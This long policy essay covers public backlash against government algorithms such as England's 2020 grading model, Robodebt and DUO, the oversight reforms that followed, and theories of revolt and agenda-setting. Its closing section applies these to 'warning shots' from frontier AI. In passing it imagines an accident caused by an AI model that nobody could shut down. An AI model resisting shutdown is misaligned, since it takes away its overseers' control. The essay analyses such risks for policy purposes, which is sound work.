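People seem more forgiving of software, but students still demonstrated against a grading model, possibly because they blamed whoever chose it. The anger at the company for merely using an algorithm supports this explanation. So does an experiment in which Bigman and colleagues told some of their 783 participants who had programmed the software. When the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, outrage was 5.83 out of 7, practically the same as for a human discriminator (5.85). When they worked for a company run by women and known for equal pay, it was 4.96. Apparently, owners avoid less blame by using an algorithm when people can see somebody with bad motives behind it.

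By contrast, people judged the company less harshly and held it less liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. But the liability question was about intentional prejudice, which depends on motive. A minister can deserve blame for sending welfare recipients false debts without disliking them. The outrage deficit may therefore matter less for plain errors, or for a policy that officials chose openly, than for hidden discrimination. Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", which had no motives, but the public still blamed his education secretary.

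Software can also harm many more people at once than an official can. Bigman and colleagues mention that this could increase outrage, but they didn't test it, and the human and the algorithm in their stories had the same hiring record. Longoni and colleagues adapted a news report on MiDAS so that, in one version, a single state employee wrongly accuses people all over Michigan. Matching the scale of harm makes the comparison clean, but it removes one of the main differences between software and officials.

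Scale could outweigh the outrage deficit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30% of people wronged by an official would complain, but only 25% of those wronged by software would. That is a drop of a sixth, like the one in the main outrage experiment. An official who wrongs 200 people would then get 60 complaints, while software that wrongs 40,000 would get 10,000.

The cases suggest that harming many people isn't enough to cause a revolt, since Robodebt survived for years despite its size. Scale probably matters most when victims can see that others were harmed too, as England's pupils could.

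A third possibility is that people revolt because nobody can explain an individual result. The experiments by Starke and Lünich, Longoni and colleagues, and Bigman and colleagues don't test this, because the researchers didn't vary whether participants got an explanation. The cases are mixed. In Arkansas, nobody could explain individual results, and that was part of the reason for the lawsuit. But Ofqual published its method in great detail on results day, and students protested anyway. Robodebt's calculation was simple enough for a newspaper to explain in a paragraph, and it sounded worse to people once they understood it.

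People seem to want a reason that is about them. "Other pupils at your school did badly" fully explains a lowered grade, but it leaves out everything the pupil did. Newman and colleagues describe a similar complaint.

Of the three explanations, blame for the people in charge has the most experimental support, while the evidence for scale comes mainly from real events.

### Bystanders and people with something to lose

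The puzzle may also arise because Bigman and colleagues, as they point out, studied people whom the discrimination did not affect. In their British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did. The difference was smaller among women, and only borderline significant. Newman and colleagues and Lavanchy and colleagues focused on the people being judged, and found that algorithms seemed less fair to them.

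So people may be fairly forgiving of software unless it is making decisions about them. That would fit the cases quite well. In England and Boston, the people affected were numerous and well connected enough to start a revolt by themselves. Most Australians never received a Robodebt letter, and those who did had to persuade a public that could easily assume the computer was right.

Even the participants who imagined being job applicants had no job at stake. Bigman and colleagues paid most participants between 30 and 60 cents, and moving a slider to 90 takes no courage, whereas joining a demonstration takes at least a day. People also decide whether to protest partly by looking at whether others will, which someone answering alone on a screen can't do. We therefore can't infer from a 12-point difference in outrage how many more people would protest outside a ministry.

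Newer experiments use more realistic settings but still rely on stated opinions. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, asked 4,200 people about AI in policing. They varied two choices that governments face: whether a local sheriff or the FBI used the AI, and whether it made predictions about the public or looked for misconduct by officers. The outcomes were people's stated trust and support.

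### Who objects in Allegheny County

Surveys can at least reach people who live under such systems. In spring 2021, Lin, Schwanke and colleagues surveyed 1,566 residents of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh (*The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County*, 2023). The city and county had used algorithms for purposes including traffic lights, child-welfare screening, pretrial risk assessment and predictive policing.

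Only 8% of residents said they knew of any algorithm the city or county used to make decisions. More recognised one from a list, with 52% having heard of the one for traffic lights and 29% of predictive policing, the second most recognised, less than a year after the students' petition against it in Pittsburgh. A third had heard of nothing on the list, which limits how many people could revolt.

Among respondents, 71% agreed that governments should use algorithms in transport, but only 37% agreed for criminal justice and 37% for social services. The simplest explanation is that a bad decision about bail or child custody can change a life, while a bad decision about a traffic light delays people by a few minutes.

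The most common worry was secrecy (73%), followed by too little public involvement and outsiders getting access to the data (65% each). These figures are probably somewhat high, because people had to agree or disagree with statements of concern, such as one about "black boxes", and it is easy to agree with such statements.

Objections were stronger among people who have more reason to fear the systems. In the non-White groups, 17–21% of respondents strongly disagreed with using algorithms in criminal justice, compared with 7% of White respondents. For public housing, the figures were 11–15% and 4%. Non-White residents were 1.87 times as likely as White residents to know that the government used algorithms. People who dealt with any of the local services in the survey were 2.8 times as likely to know as people who dealt with none.

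The sample came from a registry of research volunteers, and about one in five of those invited completed the survey. Lin and colleagues weighted the answers to match the county's age, gender, ethnicity, education and income, but weighting can't correct for people who answered because they already cared about the subject. Awareness in the county as a whole may therefore have been even lower than 8%.

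## Which rules and institutions lasted after the scandals

People can object to a system only if they know it exists, so several governments responded to scandals by promising to list the software they use to make decisions about the public. Others set up supervisory bodies, banned particular uses, or required a person to check each decision. Some of these reforms have lasted more than three years, but few of them let anyone stop a system.

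### Lists of government software

In November 2021, 15 months after the revolt over exam grades, the British government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies describe a tool and its effect on decisions. Few public bodies used it while it was voluntary. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it. That December, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out which tools departments had to record.

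In August 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had 55 government tools on its own list and rated 38 of them as having low transparency, according to Stuart, in *Updated PLP resource on government’s use of automatic decision making*. The official list had nine entries that autumn. After the press pointed this out, departments began to fill in the forms. The Data in government blog's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 26 new records from central government and 10 from devolved and local bodies within a few months. By April 2026 the total had reached 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

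The government also met its target of publishing a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. However, the target excluded the agencies attached to departments and any tools that departments had overlooked. One of the new records covers the Met Office's weather supercomputer, which is unlikely to provoke public opposition. ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI* says that many high-risk British systems known to campaigners are still missing.

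The Dutch government opened its own register in December 2022, but it was still missing most reported AI systems when auditors checked in 2024. The auditors also found that government bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of their AI systems.

Australia has required its agencies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many statements were hard to find or contained little useful information (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* calls the duty "toothless" because agencies face no penalty for ignoring it and no public central register shows which agencies have complied. The government had also scrapped a promised advisory body on AI (Johnson, *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*, 2026).

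Stricter rules may not be enough either. American federal agencies must list their AI systems and stop using high-impact ones that lack minimum safeguards. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, find that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have failed to meet even minimal transparency standards, although an immigrant facing deportation has much more reason to want that list than most people have to want the Met Office's.

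### Dutch safeguards and the next scandal

The Dutch government also published a human rights assessment in 2021, a set of questions for officials to work through before they use an algorithm. In 2022 parliament voted to ask the government to make the assessment compulsory, but the vote was not binding. The EU has delayed the AI Act duties that would require a similar assessment.

In January 2023 the Dutch Data Protection Authority opened a unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. The unit publishes regular reports on risks and helps other regulators work together, but it can't shut down a system by itself. The Data Protection Authority can order organisations to stop using personal data unlawfully and can fine them. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the childcare benefits scandal, although the money only moved from one part of the state to another.

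Lawyers and journalists, rather than these safeguards, uncovered the next scandal. For about a decade, the student finance agency, DUO, had used a risk profile to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from home to get a larger grant. Students scored higher if they were young, in vocational education or living close to their parents. DUO did not use ethnicity, but students with a migration background were more likely to fit the profile. Lawyers noticed that nearly all their clients accused of this fraud had such a background, and journalists published the story in June 2023.

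DUO stopped using the profile soon afterwards. An outside investigation found indirect discrimination in March 2024, the minister apologised, and that November the government promised €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. The reversal came within weeks of public exposure, compared with more than two years in the childcare case. Ministers may have learned from the earlier scandal to give way sooner. But repaying the students also cost a small fraction of what the childcare victims were owed, and that lower cost could explain the difference.

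Amsterdam caught a problem earlier. The city built a model to pick welfare applications for investigation, tested it for bias and piloted it in 2023. During the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, and the city dropped it, according to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw*. Officials had decided in advance to measure bias, and they could easily return to the existing procedure because they did not yet depend on the model.

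### What Australia did with the Royal Commission's advice

In November 2023 the Australian government accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations on Robodebt, some of them only "in principle". Several of the oversight recommendations have become law. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024 and must publish its significant decisions, unlike the old tribunal, whose rulings against income averaging stayed private. Officials had misled the ombudsman during Robodebt, and a 2025 Act strengthened the ombudsman's power to get information from agencies.

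The government has done less about automation itself. The commission wanted a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit those decisions. Under the framework, outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The government began consulting on a framework in November 2024, but it appears not to have passed laws to create either the framework or the body. From 10 December 2026, a separate privacy reform will require organisations to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make using software. Someone with a false debt could then learn from the policy that software was involved, but not how it had calculated the debt.

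But in late 2025 Parliament retrospectively legalised another form of income averaging used to calculate debts. For years, when a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights, officials had assumed that the person earned the money evenly over the pay period. The ombudsman found this unlawful in 2023. The error was usually smaller than Robodebt's, because it spread income over one pay period rather than a year. Parliament also offered affected people modest payments. Averaging annual tax data is still discredited, but the government avoided recalculating many other debts.

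The biggest current dispute concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for more than 700,000 disabled people. In 2021 the government of the day planned to have outside assessors score people's needs with standard questionnaires, and to use the scores to set budgets. Critics called it "robo-planning". State governments refused to support the plan, and ministers dropped it that July.

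A similar idea came back under a new government. *Guardian Australia* reported in December 2025 that an assessor would interview each person using a standard tool, and software would then turn the answers into a budget. Staff would not be able to change the result. On appeal, the tribunal could order another assessment but could no longer set a different budget. If the formula set budgets too low for people with a rare condition, a second assessment would probably produce the same shortfall.

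For *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, Weisenberger (2026) interviewed plan managers, who handle participants' budgets. The article argues that taking people out of the process will damage lives. The plan managers have their own interests at stake. On 30 July the minister, Jenny McAllister, accused some of them of poor service and conflicts of interest, and announced that the government would choose a panel of approved plan managers. But the worry about appeals doesn't depend on whether plan managers are trustworthy. In Arkansas and Idaho, people whose care an algorithm had cut won their cases because a court could examine the calculation.

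The government has a reasonable case for a standard formula, because individual planners can set different budgets for people with the same needs. But consistency doesn't require taking away a tribunal's power to correct a budget.

### Britain loosens its rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of Britain's data protection law, inherited from the EU, gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made "solely" by software. A body could make such decisions only if a contract required them, a law authorised them, or the person explicitly consented. The article did not help pupils in 2020. Ofqual maintained that its grades were not automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part.

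The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that, for decisions made since 5 February 2026, the law has changed from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. People must be able to learn about the decision, give their side, ask for a person to step in, and contest the result. Littler's *Key Provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* notes that the remaining restriction covers only decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

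Suppose a council wants software to refuse applications for emergency help with rent, using only income and bank balances. Before February, the council would have needed one of the three exceptions. It can now use the software if it has an ordinary legal ground for using the data and provides the safeguards. If the software also uses medical records, the stricter rule still applies.

The Act is arguably tougher in one respect, because it counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Having an official click "approve" without looking at the case shouldn't be enough to avoid the safeguards. The regulator had already interpreted the old law this way, but the principle is now in statute. What counts as meaningful is still open, though a minister can settle it by regulation for particular kinds of cases, under both the new general rules and the parallel ones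 for law enforcement (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018).

The regulator must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The regulator consulted on separate, non-binding guidance until the end of May 2026. Reed Smith's *ICO’s AI code of practice on the horizon* found no date for the code itself.

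### The welfare department's new test

A system can affect people without making a decision in the legal sense. In November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model that picks which claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, to review. Staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), but researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

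Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review checks whether someone is getting the right amount, so it can find underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud. A review can also do harm before anyone finds an error. A charity officer told the Big Issue that when review teams suspend claims, they can stay suspended for months.

If errors are uncommon, even a good model will mostly select people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 10% of all claims contain an error, and 30% of the claims the model selects do. That's three times better than choosing at random, but seven in ten of the people selected have correct claims and still have to prove it. If those people are disproportionately disabled or foreign, careful decisions at the end of the review don't undo the unequal selection.

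The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already used a model to flag risky requests for advance payments, and The Independent reported on an earlier finding that the department's fraud software had shown bias by factors including age. In a letter to MPs in December 2025, the DWP said the advances model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, these were the first public figures on the model's effect. They came from questions in Parliament rather than the transparency register.

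Parliamentary questions don't always get full answers. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The minister answered that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This doesn't rule out a model that sends a claim to a reviewer, who then refers it. The answer contained no figures for any group.

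Nothing suggests that the new model calculates debts or cuts payments as Robodebt did. But the reviews, like Robodebt, are tied to promised savings. They are part of the department's plan to save a gross £14.6 billion through fraud, error and debt work by 2030–31. The small savings from the last model suggest that the department could give up this one fairly easily, but stopping the reviews would be much harder.

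### City bans on police facial recognition

Bans can stop a system outright. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using facial recognition, and about 20 other local governments followed, including Boston and Portland. Campaigners argued that the software made more mistakes on darker-skinned faces and would let police track anyone who walked past a camera.

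Some governments soon relaxed their bans on police use of facial recognition. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020, but in July 2022 it allowed police to use the technology to investigate violent crime. In July 2021, Virginia began barring local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval. A year later, the state let them use it again, as long as the software reached 98% accuracy in federal tests. Reuters linked these reversals to rising crime, and developers had also improved the software by then. But accuracy in a laboratory test is a poor guide to accuracy on a blurred frame from a shop camera.

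Police also found ways around the bans. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. The newspaper found in 2025 that a private camera network in New Orleans had been sending live facial recognition alerts to officers' phones for about two years, although the 2022 rules did not allow this. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

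Most of the local bans on police facial recognition, including San Francisco's, seem to still be law. They probably reduced searches even where officers got around them by asking another force to run a search, since that takes more effort than using their own software. Nobody can say by how much without figures for searches before and after a ban.

### Insurance laws that put a clinician in charge

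American states have recently chosen a milder approach to health insurers. In 2023 ProPublica reported that software at the insurer Cigna flagged claims in which the diagnosis and treatment did not match, and that the company's doctors then rejected more than 300,000 of them over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process sped up payments to doctors. Plaintiffs sued other insurers, alleging that they used predictions to cut off elderly patients' care.

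California responded with a law that took effect in January 2025. Under it, software may help an insurer assess a claim, but only a doctor or another qualified clinician can deny care as medically unnecessary. That clinician must consider the patient's own circumstances. Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska passed similar laws. Texas went further and barred software from making such denials "wholly or partly".

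These laws are in force, but they are too recent to count as lasting change. They also leave out many patients, because federal law prevents states from regulating the health plans of employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, and such plans cover most Americans with insurance from work. In January 2026 the federal government began a trial in six states that uses AI to help decide whether the public Medicare programme will pay for certain treatments. As under the state laws, clinicians must approve the refusals.

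Cigna already used doctors as human reviewers, so a law that only requires a doctor's signature would allow much of what made people angry. Preventing those practices depends largely on whether regulators enforce the duty to look at the individual patient. Inspectors could check, for instance, how long doctors spend on each denial or how many denials patients overturn on appeal.

### Whether people can oversee algorithms

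The most common remedy for automated decisions is to add a human reviewer, but Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this mostly doesn't work. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed that officials could use their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

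Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid, because an agency can add an official who approves everything. People who can overrule software often defer to it even when other evidence contradicts it, and training reduces this habit without removing it. Police in London thought that a facial recognition system's matches were right about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often rejected software's recommendations to release defendants before trial. This tended to put more people in jail, and judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on others with the same score.

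Explaining how the software works doesn't reliably help either. In several experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

The difficulty is partly arithmetic. Imagine an algorithm that makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer overturns 60% of the wrong ones and only 10% of the right ones, which sounds like good judgement. But that fixes 60 mistakes and creates 90 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 130. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

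h / f > (1 − e) / e

where e is the algorithm's error rate, h is the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns, and f is the share of its right decisions that the reviewer overturns. With an error rate of 10%, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The better the algorithm, the harder this gets.

The formula weights all mistakes equally, though some often do more harm than others. A reviewer who looks only at refusals and sometimes grants a benefit too generously may make more errors and still do less harm. Green's critics therefore have a good reason not to judge review by accuracy alone.

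Green also argues that human oversight makes bad systems easier to defend. An agency can praise its software for being more objective than its staff, then point to the staff when asked about errors. Austria's employment service did this with an algorithm that influences the help jobseekers get, calling it a "second opinion". After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies that made the system blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

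MiDAS fits the first argument, since many of its fraud findings were wrong even when staff had helped make them. The assurance that DWP staff will make every decision fits the second argument, because even if true, it doesn't show whether the model picks the right people. Reed Smith reports that in recruitment, many organisations that claimed to have human review applied it inconsistently or superficially.

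But some studies suggest that human reviewers do exercise judgment. Allegheny County's child-welfare department uses a score to help staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a while a technical fault produced wrong scores, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Green acknowledges this study. In 2022, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues estimated that if staff had always followed the tool, the shares of Black and white children investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points, and that the workers' own decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The workers clearly weren't just approving the tool's recommendations, though the smaller gap doesn't prove that they made better decisions about individual children.

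Dutch experiments published by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in 2023 also found no sign that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert giving the same advice. In one experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype. Civil servants tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal did not show this pattern, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made them more alert. If so, public anger changed how officials used algorithms without any new rule, but a single test can't show whether the effect lasted.

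*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) offers a different reply. It agrees that lawmakers often add a person without thinking about what the person is for, but points out that a reviewer can do more than correct errors, such as slow down a harmful process, take responsibility or treat someone with respect. This fits the experiments in which people felt reduced to numbers. But people may also accept a wrong decision more readily when a sympathetic official delivers it, a risk Green would recognise.

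The mixed results probably reflect what the reviewers had to work with. Staff in Allegheny County had the details of the call as well as the score, and they could ignore the score. Cigna's doctors apparently didn't open the patient's file. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for London councils, says that review should be timely, meaningful and competent. That is sensible, but the guidance doesn't specify how many cases an official can check in an hour. A council that adopts software to save staff time will be under pressure to limit the time staff spend on review.

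Green seems right that human review shouldn't be the main safeguard, but the evidence doesn't justify dismissing it. Green proposes instead that before an agency uses an algorithm, it explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any planned human review works. The agency would publish this justification and could use the algorithm only after democratic approval. Missouri came close to this when it published its home-care algorithm for comment and then abandoned it. A council or legislature can still approve a bad system, and New Orleans voted to bring facial recognition back.

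### Which reforms survived, and which wore away

The table compares the main reforms, and its first date column shows when each began. The Australian statements and the Californian law are too recent to pass a three-year test.

| Reform | Began | Position in late 2026 | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK transparency standard | 2021 | In use, compulsory for central government | No |
| Dutch algorithm register | 2022 | In use, but very incomplete when audited in 2024 | No |
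| Dutch algorithm supervision unit | 2023 | In use | Only through its parent authority |
| Australian AI transparency statements | 2025 | In force, patchy compliance | No |
| UK limit on solely automated decisions | 2018 | Much narrower since February 2026 | Yes, where it still applies |
| San Francisco facial recognition ban | 2019 | In force, with some evasion | Yes |
| Virginia's limit on police facial recognition | 2021 | Replaced by permission in 2022 | Yes, while it lasted |
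| California's health insurance law | 2025 | In force | No, but a clinician must make denials |

Systems that a revolt or court has stopped usually don't return under the same name. England hasn't gone back to a grading model, and Australia hasn't gone back to raising debts from averaged tax data alone. But officials still have the problem the system was meant to solve, and they often introduce something similar. Lighthouse Reports found in 2022 that Dutch authorities were still profiling neighbourhoods with methods like SyRI's, two years after the court ruling. A law that took effect in 2025, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI", lets Dutch agencies pool data to look for crime and fraud, though with more safeguards than SyRI had. Australian officials also returned to a similar way of setting disability budgets after an earlier one was stopped.

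Registers easily survive without enforcement, perhaps because they cost little and threaten nobody, but departments don't fill them in unless they are pressed to. British departments recorded few tools for three years, then many more once journalists were counting and the government had set a deadline. Because the pressure came from the prime minister's own side as well as from outside, this doesn't show that embarrassment alone would have worked.

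General limits have held up less well. Mark and Morison argue that the United States, the EU and China have all softened their approach since 2024 to encourage innovation, though their evidence is mainly policy documents that they chose for prominence. In June 2021, only ten months after students had chanted against an algorithm, a British government taskforce recommended abolishing Article 22. Virginia reversed course within a year. Both moves came so soon that fading public attention doesn't explain them very well. Economic growth seems to have mattered more in Britain, and fighting crime in Virginia.

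There are exceptions. While Britain was preparing to loosen Article 22, the EU's highest court strengthened the European version. It ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even when the lender's staff formally make the decision. The state insurance laws also added limits while other governments were relaxing theirs. The San Francisco ban has lasted seven years despite a large change in the city's politics on crime.

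Some of the most durable changes had little to do with algorithms. In 2020 the Netherlands changed the rule that had ruined many parents, giving its benefits authority more room to avoid disproportionate repayment demands. In England, Ofqual now asks schools to keep evidence of pupils' work, which appeals lacked in 2020, in case exams are cancelled again.

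## When outrage becomes regulation, in theory and in the debate on frontier AI

Boston's parents defeated a timetable that had not yet harmed anyone, while Robodebt sent unlawful demands to hundreds of thousands of people and continued for almost three years despite the outcry. So the amount of harm doesn't determine whether people revolt or whether the rules change afterwards. Sociologists and political scientists have theories about both. People who work on frontier AI are having a similar argument about whether a serious AI accident would lead governments to act.

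### Why revolts are hard to see coming

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) starts from the fact that people have different thresholds for joining a collective action. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person will. The main example is a riot, but the reasoning also applies to strikes, petitions and anything else that feels safer once others have done it.

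Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 are rioting.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot would shrink from 100 people to one.

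In general, let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, once 1% are rioting, 2% have a low enough threshold to riot, so the number grows. In the second crowd, that share is still 1%.

The jump also occurs in less artificial crowds. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about six people riot when the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly everyone does when it is slightly above. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 formed at random in a city whose thresholds are evenly spread from 0 to 99. In 51% of them, at most one person riots. A newspaper would probably call one crowd radical and the next law-abiding, although both came from the same population.

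Real people don't follow a threshold exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave everyone some chance of joining too early or dropping out. At one of their settings, somebody with a threshold of 2 joins about 45% of the time after seeing a single rioter, so one missing threshold is much less likely to stop the riot. They found that a little randomness makes the outcome more predictable and can start a cascade without an instigator, especially in a large group. The 100-person example therefore probably exaggerates how fragile a big revolt is. Revolts are still hard to forecast because nobody measures thresholds in advance.

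In a related theory, Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that revolts surprise even the people in charge because those who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found the country stable. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive.

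In this model, a person sides openly with the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here S is the share of the public expected to support the opposition (weighted by influence), and x is how far a person privately agrees with it, from 0 to 1. F and f are the social rewards for siding with the opposition and the government, and N is the value of being honest about one's views. Suppose each side's reward is 10 times its expected share of the public, and honesty is worth 6 times how closely a person's public position matches their private one. A person with x = 0.9 then speaks out once S reaches 26%, while a person with x = 0.6 waits until it reaches 44%.

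Shame kept many Robodebt recipients quiet, as fear of a regime can. The risk of looking like a cheat falls as more people tell the same story.

The theory fits frontier AI less well. In a democracy, most people can say they dislike AI without much risk, and those who keep quiet are more likely to be busy or unsure than afraid. The theory may better fit employees of AI companies, or politicians who worry about looking hostile to innovation.

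The threshold model still implies that polls will be a poor guide to when people revolt over AI, and that two countries with the same opinions may react very differently to the same accident. It also suggests that the number of accidents matters. If each accident had a 10% chance of setting off a large revolt, the chance of at least one revolt after ten accidents would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even if nobody's views had changed. This calculation assumes that people would find the tenth accident as shocking as the first.

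Kuran also warns that a revolution looks inevitable in hindsight, because people then talk openly about grievances they used to hide. Hindsight can distort how we read the many warnings that Ofqual received in 2020 too. They are easy to find now, but we don't know how many other agencies received similar warnings and never faced a revolt.

### What attention leaves behind

In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs gave a gloomy account of how public attention to a problem rises and fades, which he called the issue-attention cycle. A problem exists for some time before most people notice it. Then the public becomes alarmed and very eager to solve it. As people gradually realise what a solution would cost, they lose interest, and for a long time afterwards the problem gets only occasional attention.

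Downs didn't test this with data, and left it unclear whether governments act before the public loses interest. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) examined 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In most policy areas, this activity had a clear peak decade. Where they could compare the periods before and after the peak, as in defence and welfare, activity was on average 66% higher after it than before. Public attention had faded, but the agencies it had produced remained, with their own staff and budgets.

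That is encouraging for reformers, though I would not lean on the 66% too heavily.

The federal government was growing for much of this period, which could have raised activity everywhere. A new agency can also exist for decades without doing much. Britain's transparency standard remained in place through three years when few public bodies used it.

If Downs's cycle applies to AI, a new regulator is most likely to be created soon after an alarming event, before companies and their customers have worked out what they would have to give up. Downs thought public interest was most likely to fade when a problem hurts a minority and comes from something that benefits many others. AI fits that description as long as most of its users are satisfied. If it put a large share of people out of work, interest might last much longer.

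The political scientist John Kingdon was more interested in what the law says when it passes. In his account, problems, proposals and politics develop mostly separately. A policy window opens when officials are worried about a problem, a workable proposal exists and the political mood favours it. People who have been promoting a solution for years then present it as the answer to the current problem. The window soon closes, so a proposal that still needs drafting usually misses it.

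This implies that the content of a law passed after an AI accident will depend heavily on which bills are already drafted, and perhaps less on the accident itself. An accident caused by a model nobody could shut down might still lead to an incident-reporting law, because several legislatures already have one to copy. Congress has bills that would let the government block dangerous models, so a federal law passed after an accident could be stronger.

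In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studies the focusing events that open these windows. Focusing events are sudden, rare and harmful, and he compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had argued over oil spill law for fourteen years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The spilled oil was easy to see, and Congress passed a law the next year. Birkland concludes that the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 had less concrete results. It released little radiation, and people were already bitterly divided over nuclear power.

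That may understate the effect of Three Mile Island. The American regulator changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body within the year. But the comparison suggests that an AI accident with visible damage would do more to bring about legislation than an equally worrying one described only in a technical report. It also suggests acting before AI becomes a party-political issue. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia entry on focusing events, cautions that their effects vary by period and policy area, so the response to oil spills may not be a good guide to the response to AI accidents.

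In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy on a subject often stays nearly the same for years, because a small group of insiders controls it and the public has a favourable image of it. When that image changes, critics take the issue to other committees, courts and levels of government, and policy can change a lot in a short time. Nuclear power was one of their main examples.

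For frontier AI, this theory predicts a long period of weak rules, then a burst of several strong ones, probably starting where the companies have least influence. It also predicts that the rules made in the burst will be hard to change. It doesn't predict when the burst will come, so a supporter can always reply that it hasn't happened yet. Virginia's limit on police facial recognition lasted a year, which is slight evidence against the idea that new rules stay in place for long.

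### Eight conditions for a warning shot

In debates about AI risk, a warning shot is an AI-caused event, short of catastrophe, that might persuade people to restrain AI. Some people who want stricter rules expect such an event to create much of the political support they need.

In August 2026, writers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants a halt to frontier AI development, published a framework for judging whether that is realistic. They were asking about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A warning shot succeeds, in their sense, only if it leads to effective action against that danger. They think it would have to meet eight conditions:

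- **Likely:** the event is plausible in the first place.
- **Timely:** it happens while governments can still prevent the larger disaster.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
- **Sudden:** people experience a single moment rather than a gradual change.
- **Unexpected:** it doesn't fit what they already believed.
- **Attributed to AI:** people think AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- **Producing backlash:** it turns people against further AI development rather than making them want more.
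- **With a response available:** somebody has a workable policy ready.

They left the last condition out of their assessments because it depends little on the kind of event.

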